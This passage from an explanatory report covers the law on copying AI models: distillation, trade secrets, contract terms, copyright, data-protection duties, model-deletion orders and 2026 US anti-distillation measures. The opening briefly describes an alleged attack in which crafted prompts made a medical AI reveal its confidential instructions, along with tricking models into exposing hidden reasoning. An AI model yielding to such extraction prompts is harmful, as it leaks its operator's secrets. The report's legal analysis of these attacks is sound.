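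Hidden reasoning traces fit the precedent better, because the provider tries to keep them secret and the copier has to trick the model into revealing them. The medical AI company OpenEvidence made a similar accusation when it sued its competitor Pathway Medical in a US court in February 2025. It alleged that Pathway had used someone else's professional credentials to get access, then used specially written prompts to make OpenEvidence's model reveal its confidential instructions. The allegations combine deception with an identifiable secret, which makes for a stronger claim than one based on ordinary answers.

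The statute can apply to copying abroad if someone committed an act that furthered the theft in the United States. In 2024, an appeals court applied it to foreign sales by the Chinese radio maker Hytera. Collecting damages is harder when the company has no American assets.

### What terms of service add

A contract lets the owner forbid conduct that trade-secret law may allow. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission, according to the Reuters report *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* in The Straits Times. A customer who accepts such terms and then distils the model into a competing one breaches the contract, even if the model's answers contain no trade secret.

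The owner still has to prove who the customer was and how much the breach of contract cost. Closing the account may be its only remedy. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who buys records of other people's conversations, or trains on answers posted on the web, may never have accepted the owner's terms. The owner could sue the customer who sold the conversations. It could also accuse the buyer of inducing a breach, but it would have to show what the buyer knew.

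American courts set similar limits in two 2024 cases against Bright Data, which collects data from websites. In one, a judge found that Meta's terms did not prohibit collecting public data while logged out. In the other, a judge dismissed X's contract claim over copied posts, because X was trying to create a private copyright system that conflicted with federal law. A distiller could also argue that a contract claim conflicts with federal law in this way, although a paid service with restricted access differs from a public web page.

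In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that the owner of a database without copyright or database-right protection can still restrict its use by contract.

### Copyright and the database right

Copyright would be more useful to a model's owner than a contract because it binds everyone, but it may not cover the model's answers. A US appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work needs a human author, and the US Copyright Office concluded the same year that writing a prompt does not normally make someone the author of the answer. Even if an answer were protected, the provider might not own the rights. OpenAI's terms, for example, assign to the customer any rights OpenAI has in the output.

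It is also doubtful that copyright protects weights. People write the training program, which copyright protects, but an automatic process calculates the weights. The human choices that shape them are largely choices of method, and copyright does not protect methods. In 2025, a Beijing court considered a claim by the owner of the video app Douyin that a competitor had copied a model that turned people into cartoon characters. The court protected the model's structure and weights under unfair-competition law instead of copyright.

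Whether copyright protects a dataset depends on its contents. An expert's worked solution is a piece of writing, and a company can own the copyright if the expert assigned it. A radiologist's mark of "fracture" is closer to a fact, and the US Supreme Court decided in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that the work of collecting facts doesn't make them copyrightable. An original selection or arrangement of facts can still be protected.

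If a model memorises protected writing, its weights may contain an infringing copy. A Munich court reached that conclusion in November 2025 about song lyrics in OpenAI's models. A week earlier, the High Court in London had found that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of its training pictures, because the model did not store them. These were first decisions about different models under different laws. They suggest that the owner of a stolen text collection would have the strongest claim over passages the thief's model can reproduce.

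The EU also has a *database right*, which lasts 15 years and prevents others from extracting a substantial part of a database. The right depends on investment rather than originality. The Court of Justice decided in *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004) that investment in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents counts, but investment in creating them does not. A training set of tasks that experts were paid to invent may therefore be unprotected, while one made of existing scans collected from many clinics might qualify.

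American companies generally cannot claim the EU's database right, because it belongs to makers based in the EU. Under the EU's Data Act, the right also does not cover data generated by connected products, which would probably include a manufacturer's logs from its turbines. The right offers little protection against distillation, because a database consists of items that users can access individually, and a model's weights do not.

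### Duties to the people in the data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an owner who trains a model on medical records needs a legal basis for using personal data and must meet a further condition for health data, such as explicit consent or a research exemption with safeguards. The owner must use no more data than necessary, secure it appropriately, and assess the risks in advance if they are likely to be high. The owner must also have a contract that imposes corresponding duties on any supplier that processes the data.

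In the United States, HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, imposes similar security duties on hospitals, insurers and many of their suppliers. It stops applying once the owner de-identifies the data, for example by removing 18 kinds of identifying detail. The GDPR is stricter, because it still counts data without names as personal if someone could reasonably link it back to a patient.

The owner must also report breaches. The GDPR requires it to notify the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the owner must normally tell the people affected as well. HIPAA allows up to 60 days to notify patients and does not require notice if the stolen data was properly encrypted and the thief did not get the key.

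The EU's AI Act requires developers of large general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, though not the data itself. If a model is capable enough to pose what the act calls systemic risk, its developer must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

### When a model is itself personal data

If someone steals only the weights, the duty to report depends on whether the weights count as personal data. In its Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and asked regulators to decide case by case.

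Under the board's test, a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the data of any person in the training set directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. The regulator has to consider all the means that the owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. It should look at how the owner selected the training data and whether the owner used techniques such as differential privacy, as well as how well the model withstood attacks such as membership inference and training-data extraction. An owner that has kept no records of this work may fail to show that its model is anonymous.

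The hospital's fracture detector could well pass, particularly if the hospital trained it with strong differential privacy. A language model that can write out patients' letters would fail, and so would a model designed to reproduce personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice.

If the stolen model is personal data, the theft is a breach and the 72 hours start when the owner becomes aware of it. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR's notification rule does not apply. The difficult case is a model that seemed anonymous only because of its output filters, which don't stop a thief who has the weights. The board's test includes unintended third parties who might gain access, so the owner should consider theft before deciding that the model is anonymous. An owner who never did this would have three days after discovering the theft to investigate what the model had memorised.

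Ordinary distillation is probably not a personal-data breach, because the service is giving answers it was meant to give. It could be one if the answers contain patients' records.

### Orders to delete a model

Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models as well as the data behind them. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete the models it had trained on users' photos. Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and kept their photos after they closed their accounts. In 2022, the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to destroy models built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. A 2023 order required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete face-recognition models used in its shops.

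All three were settlements, so no court tested how far the FTC's power extends. In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a scoring model built on data that Kakao Pay had sent it without users' consent. In the EU, Opinion 28/2024 says that regulators may order the deletion of a model trained on unlawfully processed data if milder measures are not enough.

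Such orders increase the expected penalty for training on stolen records, since the thief may lose the computing used for training as well as the data. They also put pressure on honest owners, because a vendor that trained on patients' records without a proper legal basis could lose its product. But no regulator can retrieve weights that a company has already published, and a company with no business in the regulator's country may ignore the order.

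### American action against distillation in 2026

The US government threatened Chinese developers over distillation for much of 2026, but by early December it had not enacted a law against the practice. In April, the administration promised to crack down on foreign companies that exploited American models, according to the Associated Press in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026). A White House memorandum, NSTM-4, described foreign extraction as a threat to national security. It also called the federal computer-fraud and trade-secret laws inadequate against large-scale extraction, according to Taiwan's SUN MEDIA in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (2026).

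The same month, the House committee on China urged Congress to have extraction treated as industrial espionage. According to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, the committee wanted cases referred to the Justice Department. It also wanted DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax considered for the Entity List. American companies need a licence to export controlled goods and technology to companies on that list.

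| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum NSTM-4 | Treats foreign extraction as a national-security threat | Issued |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Public list of attackers; possible sanctions | Approved in committee; not enacted |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Official definition of distillation attacks; voluntary standards | Introduced 22 October; referred to committee |
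| Entity List penalties for distillation | Restrict exports to the copiers | Threatened in July; none reported |

The main bill has bipartisan support. A committee voted 43 to 0 for it (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*) on 22 April (Congress Docket, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*). In mid-November, Hansen (2026, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*) was still urging Congress to pass it. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses.

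Congress could also attach it to the annual defence bill. But the three measures on China that Eastland names in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* concern chips and chipmaking machines, not distillation.

The text of U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced, defines a model extraction attack as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The copier must also have done at least one of the following:

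1. got around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
2. used fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
3. broken terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs for this purpose.

Under the bill, the government could infer the copier's purpose from signs such as the volume and timing of queries. Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary of State would have to assess which foreign companies had carried out such attacks and which had sold access through fraudulent accounts. Companies on the public list could be added to the Entity List or face blocking sanctions, according to FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement of the bill.

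The third condition is contentious because it lets a private company's terms help decide who faces federal sanctions. Critics cited by SUN MEDIA would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each accusation, so that it does not rely on AI companies' word alone. The bill could apply beyond China and Russia, since "entity of concern" includes any foreign person who carries out such an attack on an American model. It would not apply to an American company that did the same thing. The committee amended the bill in April, so these details may have changed.

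The administration also raised the matter with China at talks in Chengdu in July. According to Reuters, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no specific commitments. On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for covert distillation on an industrial scale. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that no such listing had followed by mid-October. In November the government added seven Southeast Asian companies to the list, a step that *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) connects with the dispute over chip exports.

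A bill in Congress, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the standards agency NIST work with industry to define distillation attacks and recommend ways to detect and prevent them (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*). In a November report with the House committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended penalizing illicit extraction. The committees also noted that Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, is already on the Entity List. In their September advisory, the agencies accuse Z.AI of large-scale distillation through mid-2026, so a listing alone may not deter a company that can still reach American models through resellers.

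### Developers who also copied

Critics object that American developers trained their models on other people's work without permission and now demand protection for their own. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books, and that music publishers are suing it for $3 billion. OpenAI faces a group of copyright cases in New York. Anthropic has argued in court that licensing enough text to train a model like Claude would be impossible at any price. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese companies' conduct differed from their own and had received no reply by publication.

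The two cases differ in law. An author's copyright binds everyone, and the developer's usual defence in the United States is *fair use*, which allows some copying without permission. In June 2025, before the settlement, the judge in the Anthropic case ruled that training on the books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The EU instead allows commercial text and data mining of lawfully accessible works unless the rightholder has opted out.

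A model's owner usually has no copyright in the model's answers, so a distiller may not need a fair use defense. The owner's case rests instead on a broken contract, on deception such as false accounts, or on a trade secret. Anthropic can therefore argue consistently that training a model on a lawfully bought book is legal and that opening 24,000 fraudulent accounts is not.

The distinction is less convincing when a developer has ignored a website's terms. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic had collected users' posts in breach of the site's user agreement. Anthropic makes much the same complaint against those who copy its models. The use of pirated books also weakens the claim that American developers obtained their data honestly.

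Developers who compare distillation to theft because it creates a cheaper competitor also give book authors a reason to ask courts to take competitive harm seriously. Authors argue that language models flood the market with substitutes for their books. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), a US judge rejected a fair-use defence from a company that had trained a competing legal-research tool on Thomson Reuters' material, partly because of the harm to the market.

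A developer's wrong against an author does not entitle another company to open false accounts and copy the developer's model, and the author receives nothing from the copying. American courts can refuse some remedies to a claimant who has acted improperly, but generally only if the misconduct is closely connected to the claim. The objection that developers have wronged authors has more force in Congress, where developers are asking for new protection and legislators could require them to respect authors' rights in return.
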